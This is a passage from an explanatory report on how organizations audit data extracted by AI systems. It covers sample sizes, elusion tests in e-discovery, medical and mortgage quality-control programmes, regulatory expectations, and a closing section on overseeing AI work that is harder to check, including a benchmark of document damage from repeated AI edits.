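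The bigger danger is that reviewers will stop taking the alarms seriously. In the bottom row, 24 of every 25 alarms are false, and people tend to miss rare errors. An organization can limit this by setting a different threshold for each field. The manufacturer might accept hundreds of false alarms on renewal notice periods, where one missed error can commit it to buying unwanted valves for three more years, but very few on suppliers' street names.

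## How many records an audit must sample

The automatic checks don't show how many errors they missed. To estimate that number, an organization needs an audit sample, a set of records that it selects by a stated rule and compares with their sources. When errors are rare, a useful sample often contains hundreds of records.

### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a share *p* of the records in a large archive is wrong and an auditor draws *n* of them at random. All *n* are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error has the same form as the chance that a document does:

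1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 0.5% of records are wrong, a sample of 100 contains an error 39% of the time (1 − 0.995^100). An archive of 10,000 records would have 50 wrong ones, and most 100-record audits would find none of them.

| Records that are wrong | 30 sampled | 100 sampled | 300 sampled | 1,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
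| 0.5% | 14% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A sample that is large enough for a whole organization can contain too few records from a new system to reveal its errors. The VA's ordinary quality checks covered only three of its blood pressure decisions, because its regular programmes draw random samples from all claims every month. An official told VA OIG that a project this small was unlikely to be sampled and that the samples were not designed to measure accuracy for a single disability. With 27% of the decisions wrong, a sample of three had a 39% chance of containing no errors (0.73³), while a sample of ten would have had a 96% chance of containing at least one.

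### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who finds no errors will want to know how high the error rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. If 300 records contain no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, but only for samples of more than 30. The first equation still works for smaller samples. By that equation, the three error-free decisions at the VA were compatible with an error rate of up to 63%.

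*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper limit as an estimate of the error rate can distort later calculations. If a company checks 300 records from one supplier and 3,000 from another and finds no errors in either sample, the upper limits are 1% and 0.1%. A cost comparison based on these limits would make the first supplier's errors look ten times as expensive. The paper recommends combining the sample with what people already know about likely error rates. Assumptions meant to be neutral don't solve the problem, because two common ones give best estimates of 0.33% and 0.17% for the same 300 error-free records.

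Real samples often contain an error or two. With one error the upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1% of records are wrong, a company therefore needs about 300 records if it finds no errors, 474 if it finds one and 630 if it finds two. It has to fix the sample size in advance, because if it extends the sample after each error and stops when the result looks good, it will have less than 95% confidence.

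### Measuring the error rate

Measuring a rate takes a different calculation. For a margin of error *d* at 95% confidence, the sample size is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

*p* can be the expected error rate or the expected accuracy, because both give the same result. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to plan an audit of data from 300,720 hospital discharge summaries in MIMIC, a public research database. Two small Gemini models and a set of fixed rules had turned the summaries into tables. The researchers assumed 80% accuracy and wanted a margin of six points, which requires 171 cases (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.06²). They sampled 171 cases for each of ten sections of the summaries. Three doctors compared the extractions with the text and made 13,744 judgments on individual items.

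| Section | Items right | Cases with every item right |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Medications on admission | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| Discharge medications | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Physical examination | 95.2% | 80.7% |
| Past medical history | 95.2% | 72.8% |
| Test results | 92.2% | 89.5% |

The doctors recorded 454 errors. Just over half (231) were omissions and only 14 were inventions, although publicized failures give the impression that inventions are more common than omissions.

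These percentages leave out items that the doctors considered ambiguous, which made up 24% of the judgments on discharge medications. If those items counted as wrong, accuracy there would fall from 97% to about 74%. Counting them all as wrong would be too harsh, because one doctor routinely chose "ambiguous" when the note gave no strength for a drug. But auditors need to decide how to count ambiguous items before they start, because that choice can change the result far more than chance does.

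The margin of error depends on whether the auditor counts individual judgments or whole cases. The doctors made 2,761 judgments on past medical history, and if these were independent, the margin would be 0.8 points. But errors cluster in difficult cases, and some cases had two reviewers. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore repeatedly redrew whole cases from their sample and measured how much the result varied. This gave a margin of 1.5 points, about the same as 800 independent judgments would give.

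The audit also skipped the three sections that fixed rules extracted on their own, because rules give the same result every time and anyone can inspect them. In one of these sections, which records where patients went after discharge, 3.1% of values disagreed with the hospital's own table. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the table, but a fixed rule can also make the same error every time.

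The size of the archive hardly affects the margin of error unless the sample is a large share of the records. A sample of 171 gives practically the same margin for 30,000 summaries as for three million. But the VA's inspectors checked 60 of 183 decisions, so their 27% figure has a margin of about 9 points, compared with 11 if the 60 had come from a huge number of claims.

### Sampling by risk and by money

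A purely random sample spends most of its effort on ordinary records. Suppose the valve manufacturer has 9,000 contracts that began as digital files and 1,000 old scans. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 scans. With risk-group sampling, which statisticians call stratified sampling, the company draws a separate random sample from each group:

| | Contracts | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in total |
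|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital files | 9,000 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 90 |
| Scans | 1,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | | 190 (1.9%) |

The company learns that scans have ten times the error rate and can decide to recheck all of them. To estimate the overall error rate, it must weight each group's rate by the group's size. Dividing the 22 errors by the 400 sampled contracts would give 5.5%, almost three times the correct estimate.

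Financial auditors often sample in proportion to money instead. International Standard on Auditing 530, which covers audit sampling, includes this method under the name monetary-unit sampling. Each dollar has the same chance of selection, and the auditor checks the contract that contains the selected dollar. If the 10,000 contracts are worth $2 billion, the auditor can pick a random starting point and select every ten-millionth dollar, which gives 200 selections. A contract recorded at $10 million or more is certain to be selected, and one recorded at $100,000 has a 1% chance. If none of the 200 selections is overstated, the rule of three limits the overstatement to about 1.5% of the total, or $30 million.

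This works well against inflated values. It would have selected all of the roughly 1,100 VA contracts that a model recorded as worth $34 million each. But the chance of selection rises with the recorded value, so the method rarely catches values that are far too small. If the system records a contract for $1,480,000 as $1,480, the chance of selecting it falls from about 15% to about one in 6,800. Scale errors were the most common kind in several tests on company filings, so an auditor of extracted amounts should also sample the small ones, or select contracts using another source for their value, such as the payments made under them.

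### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts, and ISO 2859-1 is an international standard for such plans. In acceptance sampling, the plan sets a sample size and the largest number of errors that the buyer will tolerate. Suppose a supplier delivers extracted records in large batches. The company checks 100 from each batch and accepts it if at most one is wrong. The chance of acceptance is

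(1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99

The first term is the chance of no errors and the second is the chance of exactly one. The figures in the last column below apply if the company rechecks every record in a rejected batch and corrects all the errors.

| Records wrong on delivery | Batches accepted | Records wrong after rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 0.46% |
| 1% | 74% | 0.74% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.81% |
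| 5% | 4% | 0.19% |

An accepted batch may still be bad. A supplier with a 2% error rate will have two in five batches accepted, and 79% if a manager draws a new sample after each rejection, up to three samples in all. The plan limits the long-run average error rate after rechecks to about 0.84%, whatever the supplier delivers. Very bad batches leave few errors because the company rechecks nearly all of them. In practice, the figures in the last column are too optimistic because people who check records miss errors.

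### Sampling what the system left out

An audit of the values in a database can't find values that the extraction missed. Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those they must give to the other side. They address it with an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones.

*City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), an order from a US federal court in Illinois, uses definitions from a glossary by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack. The "null set" is every document that the search did not return or the reviewers rejected, and "elusion" is the share of those documents that are relevant. In the case, which concerned the price of a drug, the parties had agreed to search by keyword. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set with a margin of error of two percentage points,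 which requires at most 2,401 documents. The defendants objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. The court found the sample reasonable and proportionate, and said sampling could reveal the number of missed documents, which it called a "known unknown".

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. The order quotes a 2012 article's argument that a search has done reasonably well if less than 5% of the null set is relevant. Suppose a search of a million documents returns 20,000, of which 15,000 are relevant. If 5% of the other 980,000 are relevant, the search has missed 49,000 relevant documents and its recall is 23%.

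ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, therefore recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have read as well. A detailed model is the order by Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about the chicken industry. If a party uses software to decide which documents people need not read, it must sample three piles. The sample sizes in this table are Gilbert's, and the other numbers are invented:

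| Pile | Documents | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 50,000 | 450 of 500 | 45,000 |
| Reviewers rejected | 100,000 | 25 of 500 | 5,000 |
| Nobody read | 850,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 8,500 |

Estimated recall is 45,000 / 58,500, or 77%. A party that sampled only the unread pile would report 85%, because it would count all 50,000 marked documents as relevant and overlook the 5,000 that reviewers wrongly rejected. A lawyer who knows the case has to judge all 3,000 sampled documents without knowing which pile each came from. Gilbert considers a recall of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but also considers what the missed documents contain, because missing thousands of copies of a newsletter matters less than missing one email that fixes a price.

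The test is easy to apply to extraction, where the blank fields are the discarded pile. Suppose the late-delivery penalty is blank for 7,000 of the manufacturer's contracts. Someone reads 300 of them and finds a penalty clause in six. The elusion rate is 2%, so the system has missed about 140 penalties. If it recorded 2,700 correctly, its recall is about 95%.

Even this test covers only documents in the system. Gilbert's order assumes the collection is complete. If the amendment to the valve contract is in another folder, no sample of blank fields will find it.

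Courts disagree about whether the other side may see such figures. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in a case against LinkedIn, which used generative AI to make the final decision on relevance. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates. The judge refused because LinkedIn had disclosed that people were checking samples and the plaintiffs had not shown that anything was wrong with the documents they received. But it is hard to show that documents are missing without an estimate of how many are. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant while training their software. Parties can also agree in advance to exchange their elusion rates, as two did in a case described in ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*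 (2026).

### Why low-confidence records are not enough

Many organizations prefer to check records that the system marks as doubtful. This is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't give a reliable count of them. Suppose the system gives 500 of 10,000 fields a low confidence score, and 60 of those are wrong. Another 40 errors are among the 9,500 fields with high scores. People who check only the 500 will correct up to 60 errors and learn nothing about the other 40, which are silent errors like the 30 days in the valve contract.

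The high-confidence fields need their own elusion test, with a large sample. A random sample of 300 of the 9,500 fields would miss all 40 errors 28% of the time. Finding no errors in that sample would still be compatible with about 95 errors among the 9,500 fields.

### When auditors miss errors

All these formulas hold only if auditors recognize every error. If they find errors in 2% of records but catch only 70% of errors, the true rate is about 2.9% (0.02 / 0.7). Missed errors also raise the upper limit on the error rate when a sample appears clean. With 70% detection, finding no errors in 300 records puts that limit at about 1.4% instead of 1%.

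Auditors can also mark correct records as wrong. If they catch a share *s* of errors and wrongly reject a share *f* of correct records, then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

A false rejection rate of 0.5% lowers the corrected error rate from 2.9% to 2.2%, and a rate of 1% lowers it to 1.4%, which is below the measured rate. An organization can estimate the detection and false rejection rates by planting errors among records it knows to be correct, but small tests are imprecise. If an auditor finds 35 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, and the true error rate from 2.4% to 3.5%, even if the auditor rejects no correct records.

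Experts often disagree about what counts as an error. Two VA reviewers reached opposite conclusions on whether a single blood pressure reading was enough to decide a claim. In the MIMIC audit, pairs of doctors reviewed 50 of the cases in each section. They disagreed on 9.6% of the items in past medical history, although only about 5% of all judgments in that section recorded an error. If those 50 cases were typical, the two doctors seldom marked the same errors. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of prostate cancer records that will investigate such disagreements. A third reviewer, who will not see the earlier answers, will help establish whether the AI was wrong, a reviewer was wrong or the source was unclear.

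Auditors who miss some errors can still compare two systems fairly. Grossman makes this point about human judges of relevance in a summary of *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017), which reports a test of methods for finding relevant documents. If auditors miss 30% of each system's errors and measure error rates of 2% and 4%, the second system still has twice the error rate of the first. The comparison fails if one system's errors are harder to spot, as may happen when an older system garbles text and a newer one writes plausible but wrong values.

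With two auditors, a company can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose they check the same records separately and find 20 and 15 errors, 10 of which are the same. The second auditor found 10 of the first one's 20, or half. If that auditor finds half of all errors, the 15 must be half of the total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish there are. They mark some, release them, and check how many of the marked fish are in the next catch.

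The estimate is reliable only if the second auditor is no more likely to find the errors the first found than the ones the first missed, and this is rarely true. Suppose the records contain 10 obvious errors that both auditors catch and 100 subtle ones, of which the first catches 10 and the second 5. The auditors would again find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 or 11 in common, and estimate a total of about 30, when the true total is 110. It is safer to treat the result as a minimum, especially if the two auditors are AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

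### When the formulas fail

A sample provides less information when errors cluster within documents than when they are independent. The formula that converts a group of correlated models into an equivalent number of independent ones also applies to the fields of a document. If the errors within a contract have a correlation of 0.1, checking all 50 fields in six contracts provides only as much information as checking about 51 independent fields, even though the auditor checks 300. Checking one field in each of 300 contracts avoids this problem but takes longer because the auditor has to open 300 files.

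A sample also measures only the system that produced the records in it. Schwethelm and colleagues froze their models and prompts before the doctors began, so the results apply to the data they released. A company that keeps extracting new contracts can't assume its system and documents will stay the same. Suppose it checks 25 records a month and has found no errors in a year. If a model update then raises the error rate to 3%, the next month's sample still has a 47% chance of containing no errors. Combining that error-free sample with the earlier months would make the new model look even better. The company has to restart its count whenever the model, the prompt or the type of document changes, and a larger sample right after the change would reveal a problem sooner.

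Finally, the formulas apply only to records that had a chance of selection. The MIMIC researchers started with 331,793 discharge summaries and removed about 31,000 before extraction, including some with missing or disordered sections. This is reasonable for a research dataset, but the accuracy figures don't cover the removed summaries. A hospital that used the same system on all its summaries would also have to sample the kinds that the researchers removed.

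## How organizations check extracted data in practice

Few organizations publish how they check extracted data. The published accounts describe what a company, a lender or the parties to a lawsuit say they do or have promised to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

### Three layers of checks on cancer records

Flatiron Health supplies drug companies and researchers with data from the records of cancer clinics. For years it relied on human abstractors. *Real-world study of overall survival with palbociclib plus aromatase inhibitor*, which used Flatiron's data, reports that there were about 1,500 of them. To check quality, Flatiron had two abstractors extract the same patient's data, and an in-house panel settled their disagreements.

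Language models now do part of the data extraction. Flatiron checks them with a procedure it calls VALID, described in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Cohen, an oncologist at Flatiron, writes in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (2025) that the company no longer releases a model-extracted dataset without VALID.

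The first layer reuses this double abstraction. Two people work independently on a sample of patients so Flatiron can compare the model's performance with theirs. In May 2026, Ward, Qian and colleagues presented results for 373,524 US patients in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model...*, with test sets of 349 to 500. The model's F1 score was 2.10 points below the abstractors' for the first diagnosis and its date, 2.11 points below for the diagnosis of metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) and its date, and 0.52 points below for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment.

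Ward and colleagues' abstract reports these gaps but not the scores. A model two points behind abstractors who score 97 is much more useful than one two points behind abstractors who score 80. The samples are also small for such fine differences, since a score near 90% on 500 patients has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

The second layer consists of automatic checks for impossible or conflicting entries. Cohen explains that a date only a few days off can put events in the wrong order. If doctors diagnosed a patient on 2 June and began treatment on 8 June, but the model records the diagnosis as 12 June, treatment appears to have started before the diagnosis. The first layer can miss this error. In its UK test, for example, Flatiron counted a date as correct if it was within 30 days. A check on the order of events would flag the conflict, although it wouldn't show which date was wrong.

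Flatiron also looks for patterns that are possible in one patient but suspicious across thousands. In November 2026, Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues applied the procedure to 13,901 UK patients in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy...*. Of the patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis, 0.3% had surgery to remove the prostate, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. This fits normal practice, because surgery rarely helps once the cancer has spread.

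The US result is harder to interpret. The share of patients who had more than one course of drugs for hormone-sensitive metastatic cancer was 3.3 percentage points higher in the model's data than in the abstractors'. Hankinson (2026), in *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, finds this reassuring but doesn't give the abstractors' figure. The difference would be small if that figure was 30%, but would more than double a figure of 3%.

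Both layers can miss errors confined to a small group. If one pill accounts for 2% of pills prescribed and the model misses half of its prescriptions, overall recall falls by only one percentage point and no dates conflict, but a study of that pill loses half its patients. In the third layer, organizations therefore repeat clinical analyses and compare the results with those from abstracted data or an outside source.

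| Result | AI-extracted data | Comparison | Source of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: median survival on hormone-blocking drugs | 25.3 months | 24.4 months | Abstractors |
| US: median survival on PARP inhibitors, another drug type | 15.8 months | 15.9 months | Abstractors |
| UK: median survival from metastatic diagnosis, hormone-blocking drugs | 44.8 months | 42.3 months | Abstractors |
| UK: the same, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 months | 37.0 months | Abstractors |
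| UK: alive after one year, stage III | 98.9% | 97.7% | National registry |
| UK: alive after one year, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3% | National registry |
| UK: metastatic at diagnosis, 2021 | 18.6% | 16.4% | National registry |
| UK: prostate removed, 2021 | 15.6% | 14.6% | National registry |

Hankinson calls the US survival results "clinically interchangeable". They are close, but the 0.9-month gap in the first row slightly exceeds its margin of error (about 0.8 months if the two datasets are independent). The gap may therefore come from extraction errors or differences between the patients in the two datasets, rather than chance.

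Median survival is also an insensitive test for errors in individual records. If one in 20 patients in a group never took the drug, and those patients typically lived 35 months instead of 25, the group's median would rise only to about 25.4 months (assuming constant death rates).

All the researchers on both prostate studies work for Flatiron, which sells the data, and they chose which fields and analyses to present. Estevez and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy separately for different demographic groups, but neither abstract includes those figures. The results may well be right, but the Veterans Benefits Administration's review of its own summary sheets also looked excellent before inspectors checked the medical records.

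IOMED's *AI Model and Data Verification Methodology* describes a process in which physicians compare extracted data with the original text. IOMED calculates a separate sample size for each hospital, patient group and clinical concept, with a five-point margin of error. This should reveal a model that does well on average but badly on one hospital's notes. However, physicians who see the model's answer may be biased toward accepting it (automation bias). Independent abstraction avoids this problem.

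### AI document review in a copyright case

When lawyers use AI to select the documents they must give to the other side, the AI in effect fills in one yes/no field per document. In July 2026, a federal court in California approved an unusually detailed agreement on how to check such work. The case, James v. Cerebras, was brought by authors who accuse an AI company of training its models on pirated books.

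eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes a protocol that requires a party using AI to disclose the model, its version and every prompt, and to send the other side any change to a prompt within three business days. The party must also list the types of document the AI did not read, such as poor scans, and explain how it reviewed them instead.

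The party then samples the documents that the AI rejected, with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, and reports recall, precision and the elusion rate. If elusion exceeds 3%, the party must consult the other side and take corrective measures. Twigger notes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast for litigators, that many reviews use a five-point margin. A two-point margin requires a sample about six times as large.

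The agreement also covers cases where a party runs a keyword search first and gives the AI only the results. If the search finds 80% of the relevant documents and the AI recognizes 90% of those, together they find only 72%. A party that plans to combine methods must disclose this in advance and let the other side sample the excluded documents. ACEDS reports that LinkedIn used the same two steps in the lawsuit described earlier, with 25 search strings that reduced the collection to 204,444 documents. The judge allowed it because the plaintiffs had not shown that the strings were too narrow.

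Lawyers disagree about how much of this is necessary. In *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), Arnold & Porter welcomes the LinkedIn ruling, arguing that generative AI is one more prediction tool in an established process. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, worries that courts will accept AI review based on recall and precision figures. Twigger would not have agreed to the Cerebras terms and thinks only well-funded parties could meet them. Those terms are still a plan, and may be harder to carry out than to agree on.

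### Routine checks on home loans

Fannie Mae is a government-backed company that buys home loans from US lenders. It requires lenders to check loans after paying out the money. These checks began before lenders adopted language models, and they apply to a wrong income figure whether a person or an AI entered it.

Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* requires lenders to review a random sample of loans, which they use to calculate their defect rate, and other loans that they select for specific reasons. The lender has 90 days from the month of the loan to select files, review them, hear rebuttals and report. The random sample can be 10% of loans or a statistically calculated number, according to Mortgage FAQs (2021), a blog for lenders. Reviewers check the full file and reverify all the data used to approve the borrower. Confirming an income with the employer can catch an error in the document itself,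 which comparing the database with the document would miss.

The 10% option suits large lenders better than small ones. A lender that makes 100 loans a month checks ten. If 5% of its loans have a defect, the sample will contain no defective loans about 60% of the time.

Fannie Mae's *Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* explains that the lender must also grade defects by severity and set a target defect rate. The most severe grade is for loans that were ineligible for sale to Fannie Mae. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* recommends that reviewers be independent of the staff who produce the loans. A lender that hires an outside firm to review files must recheck 10% of that firm's work every month. Fannie Mae also reviews a random sample of the loans it buys (Fannie Mae, 2019).

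| | Flatiron | Cerebras agreement | Fannie Mae's lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Accuracy by field, implausible entries, clinical results | Relevant documents missed, irrelevant ones included | Share of loans with a defect, by severity |
| Random sample | 349 to 587 patients in the prostate tests | About 2,400 rejected documents | 10% of loans, or a calculated number |
| How often | Before releasing each new dataset | For each AI review | Continuously, on a 90-day cycle |
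| Who checks | The company | The party handing over the documents | The lender or its contractor, then Fannie Mae |

Of the three, only the mortgage programme has a second organization draw its own sample and keeps measuring defects after the data are in use. But its defect rate also counts loans that are defective because the borrower lied or an employee misapplied a rule, so it doesn't measure extraction errors alone. A lender would have to record the cause of each defect to know how well its AI reads payslips.

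### What regulators ask for

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, put "summarization and information extraction" at the top of the AI uses it observed, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). FINRA's 2026 oversight report covers testing AI systems for accuracy and reliability, and monitoring them once they are running. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the monitoring methods as reviewing outputs over time, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version the firm used.

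Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a two-page letter from April, requires mortgage lenders to have written AI policies, review them every year and hold their suppliers to equally protective standards. Lenders must also tell Fannie Mae on request what AI they use and how they limit its risks. The letter sets no accuracy threshold and requires no test of extracted data, so a lender could comply without knowing its error rate. The rules from Freddie Mac, the other big government-backed buyer of loans, took effect in March 2026 and go further, with audit standards and specific operational controls, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*.

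In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers extracted data when a company uses patient records as evidence about a drug or device. If a study uses AI to extract data, its plan should describe the algorithm's assumptions, the data used to build it and the measures used to validate it, according to the summary of the agency's guidance in ECA Academy's *Real-World Data*. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *FDA finalizes guidance on RWD from electronic health records* that the FDA, which finalized its guidance on data from patient records in July 2024, also recommends analyzing how misclassified patients might affect the results. This analysis is more informative than a general accuracy figure because the effect of a given error rate depends on the comparison being made.

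The FDA's later, nonbinding guidance on devices, *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), explains how the agency judges whether such data are good enough. In January 2026, the FDA and its European counterpart published shared principles for AI in drug development. According to IQVIA, these principles cover validation, transparency and management over a system's lifetime.

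### How often staff report checking

Surveys of workers give very different pictures, mostly because they ask different questions. None of the three below asked specifically about extraction.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne | Employees | 66% have used AI output in their work without evaluating it |
| Resume Now, 2026 | Over 1,000 employed US adults | 40% review AI output every time, 25% most of the time |
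| Survey reported by Onrec | 1,000 business decision-makers | 99% spend at least some time each week checking AI output |

The first figure comes from Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* and the third from Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster*. Both can be true because someone who checks one output in fifty belongs in both groups. The Onrec survey also counted quick sense checks as checking.

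In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap*, 17% of workers said they review AI output only "when something seems off", a habit that catches visible failures but misses silent errors. Resume Now sells an AI tool for writing résumés, and its respondents may have been thinking of emails rather than extracted data. All three surveys also rely on self-reports, so the true rate of checking is probably lower.

### Finding errors after the data are in use

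Reconciliation, or comparing the data with an independent database, can find errors late. Flatiron compared its totals with those in the UK registry. All four of Flatiron's figures were higher, and the share of patients with metastatic cancer at diagnosis was 13% higher in relative terms. Totals can't show whether the cause is extraction errors or a different mix of hospitals. Matching the two databases patient by patient would show which records conflict, and somebody could then check those patients' files.

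Going back to the original records can also reveal a fault in the software. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes a check of health data that a conventional program had extracted. Most of the common laboratory values matched the patients' charts, but the reviewers found that the program was built on the assumption that every visit would include vital signs such as blood pressure. When a value was missing, they used a list of other places to look. For homocysteine, a substance measured in blood, they found related information for 23 of the 52 patients they checked. The researchers worked in waves, using what they learned from the first patients to help choose the next ones.

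Complaints and appeals can expose errors in records that audits didn't sample. The man with the false diabetes diagnosis found one this way. A complaint is most useful when staff also check other records for the same error. If they correct one patient's file and call it a typo, the same fault may remain in hundreds of others.

### Tracing and repairing them

When the valve manufacturer learns that its contract has renewed, it can correct the notice period from 30 days to 90 in a minute. Finding the other contracts with the same error is much harder unless the company has recorded each value's source document and passage, the model version and prompt that produced it, and any later changes made by a person.

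A memo that the US attorney general issued on 3 December 2026 directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed and decided and what the AI did (Robinson 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo creates no new legal duties, but it mentions "zero data retention", in which the AI provider does not store prompts and outputs.

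That arrangement is useful for confidential records. Schwethelm and colleagues used it for their hospital summaries and published a list of which model handled each section. An organization that uses this arrangement has to keep its own logs, because the provider will have none to supply.

With a trail, the manufacturer can use the one error it knows about to look for others. It might find that the same model and prompt processed 3,000 of its 10,000 contracts, and that in 120 of these the passage stored as the source of the renewal period mentions termination. Someone rereads all 120 and corrects the ones that are wrong. Someone also needs to check a random sample of the other 2,880, in case the model made the same mistake with differently worded clauses.

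The company must then find the decisions that used the wrong values. It can list the contracts whose true deadline has passed and those whose deadline is close, then call the suppliers with close deadlines first. It also has to replace any spreadsheet that a buyer downloaded before the correction, because fixing the database does not change the copy.

Official requirements and sales material cover this last step in less detail. National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* reports that TRUE, a company with a guide for mortgage lenders, advises them to record where a value came from, how they validated it, whether a user changed it and how it entered their main system. The list does not cover the later use of the value to approve a loan.

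### Checking again after a model change

Debevoise suggests that firms test a model before using it and again as the model or its use changes. This is difficult when the provider controls the updates. Twigger notes that some AI tools prompt users to relaunch them almost daily, and wonders whether the Cerebras agreement requires the parties to document each new version.

An organization can keep a set of documents with checked answers and run every new version of its extraction model on them. It needs to compare the results field by field, because a new model can make fewer errors in total and still get fields wrong that the old one got right. For example, suppose the old model got 15 of 500 fields wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong. If only four of those errors are in the same fields, the new model has fixed 11 fields and broken eight.

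Rerunning the whole archive would then change at least 19 values in every 500. For 10,000 contracts with 26 fields each, that is about 9,900 changes. The new values would also overwrite corrections people had made by hand, unless the software protects them. There are too many changes for anyone to read, but the company can list them and have someone check the ones that affect a deadline or a payment.

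## What this evidence says about overseeing more capable AI

People also give AI work that is harder to check than a database entry, such as editing accounts, writing software or recommending a supplier. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to judge unaided. Extraction is an easy case for such oversight because it usually meets four conditions that other work may not.

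| Condition | In the valve contract | Method that depends on it most |
|---|---|---|
| A source document exists | The renewal clause is on file | Comparing an entry with its source |
| One item is cheap to check | Reading the clause takes about a minute | Human verification |
| Items are many and similar | The company has 10,000 contracts with the same 26 fields | Audit samples |
| Errors don't depend on the checker | The model would have copied the wrong number whoever was checking | Planted errors and AI reviewers |

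### When the AI edits the source

Extraction leaves the contract unchanged, so anyone can check the results against it. If an AI edits the document, each edit replaces the text that a checker would need. A company can keep the old versions, but it then has to separate the changes it asked for from the ones it didn't.

Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, with documents such as ledgers, recipes, subtitles and program code. Normally an expert would have to write out the correct result of every edit, so they avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into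 one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

A program written for each kind of document scores the similarity from 0 to 100. For recipes, it ignores the order of the ingredients and treats 0.2 kg of butter as equal to 200 g, but it penalizes 800 g. Each document went through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected anything in between. These are the results for the three best models and an older one:

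| | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The best three models lost 25% on average, and all 19 together lost 50%. Sudden large losses caused most of the damage, including more than 80% of the total for each of the best three. A few clean checks at the start are therefore weak evidence of how a model will do later. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1) but ended at 48.3 and 64.1.

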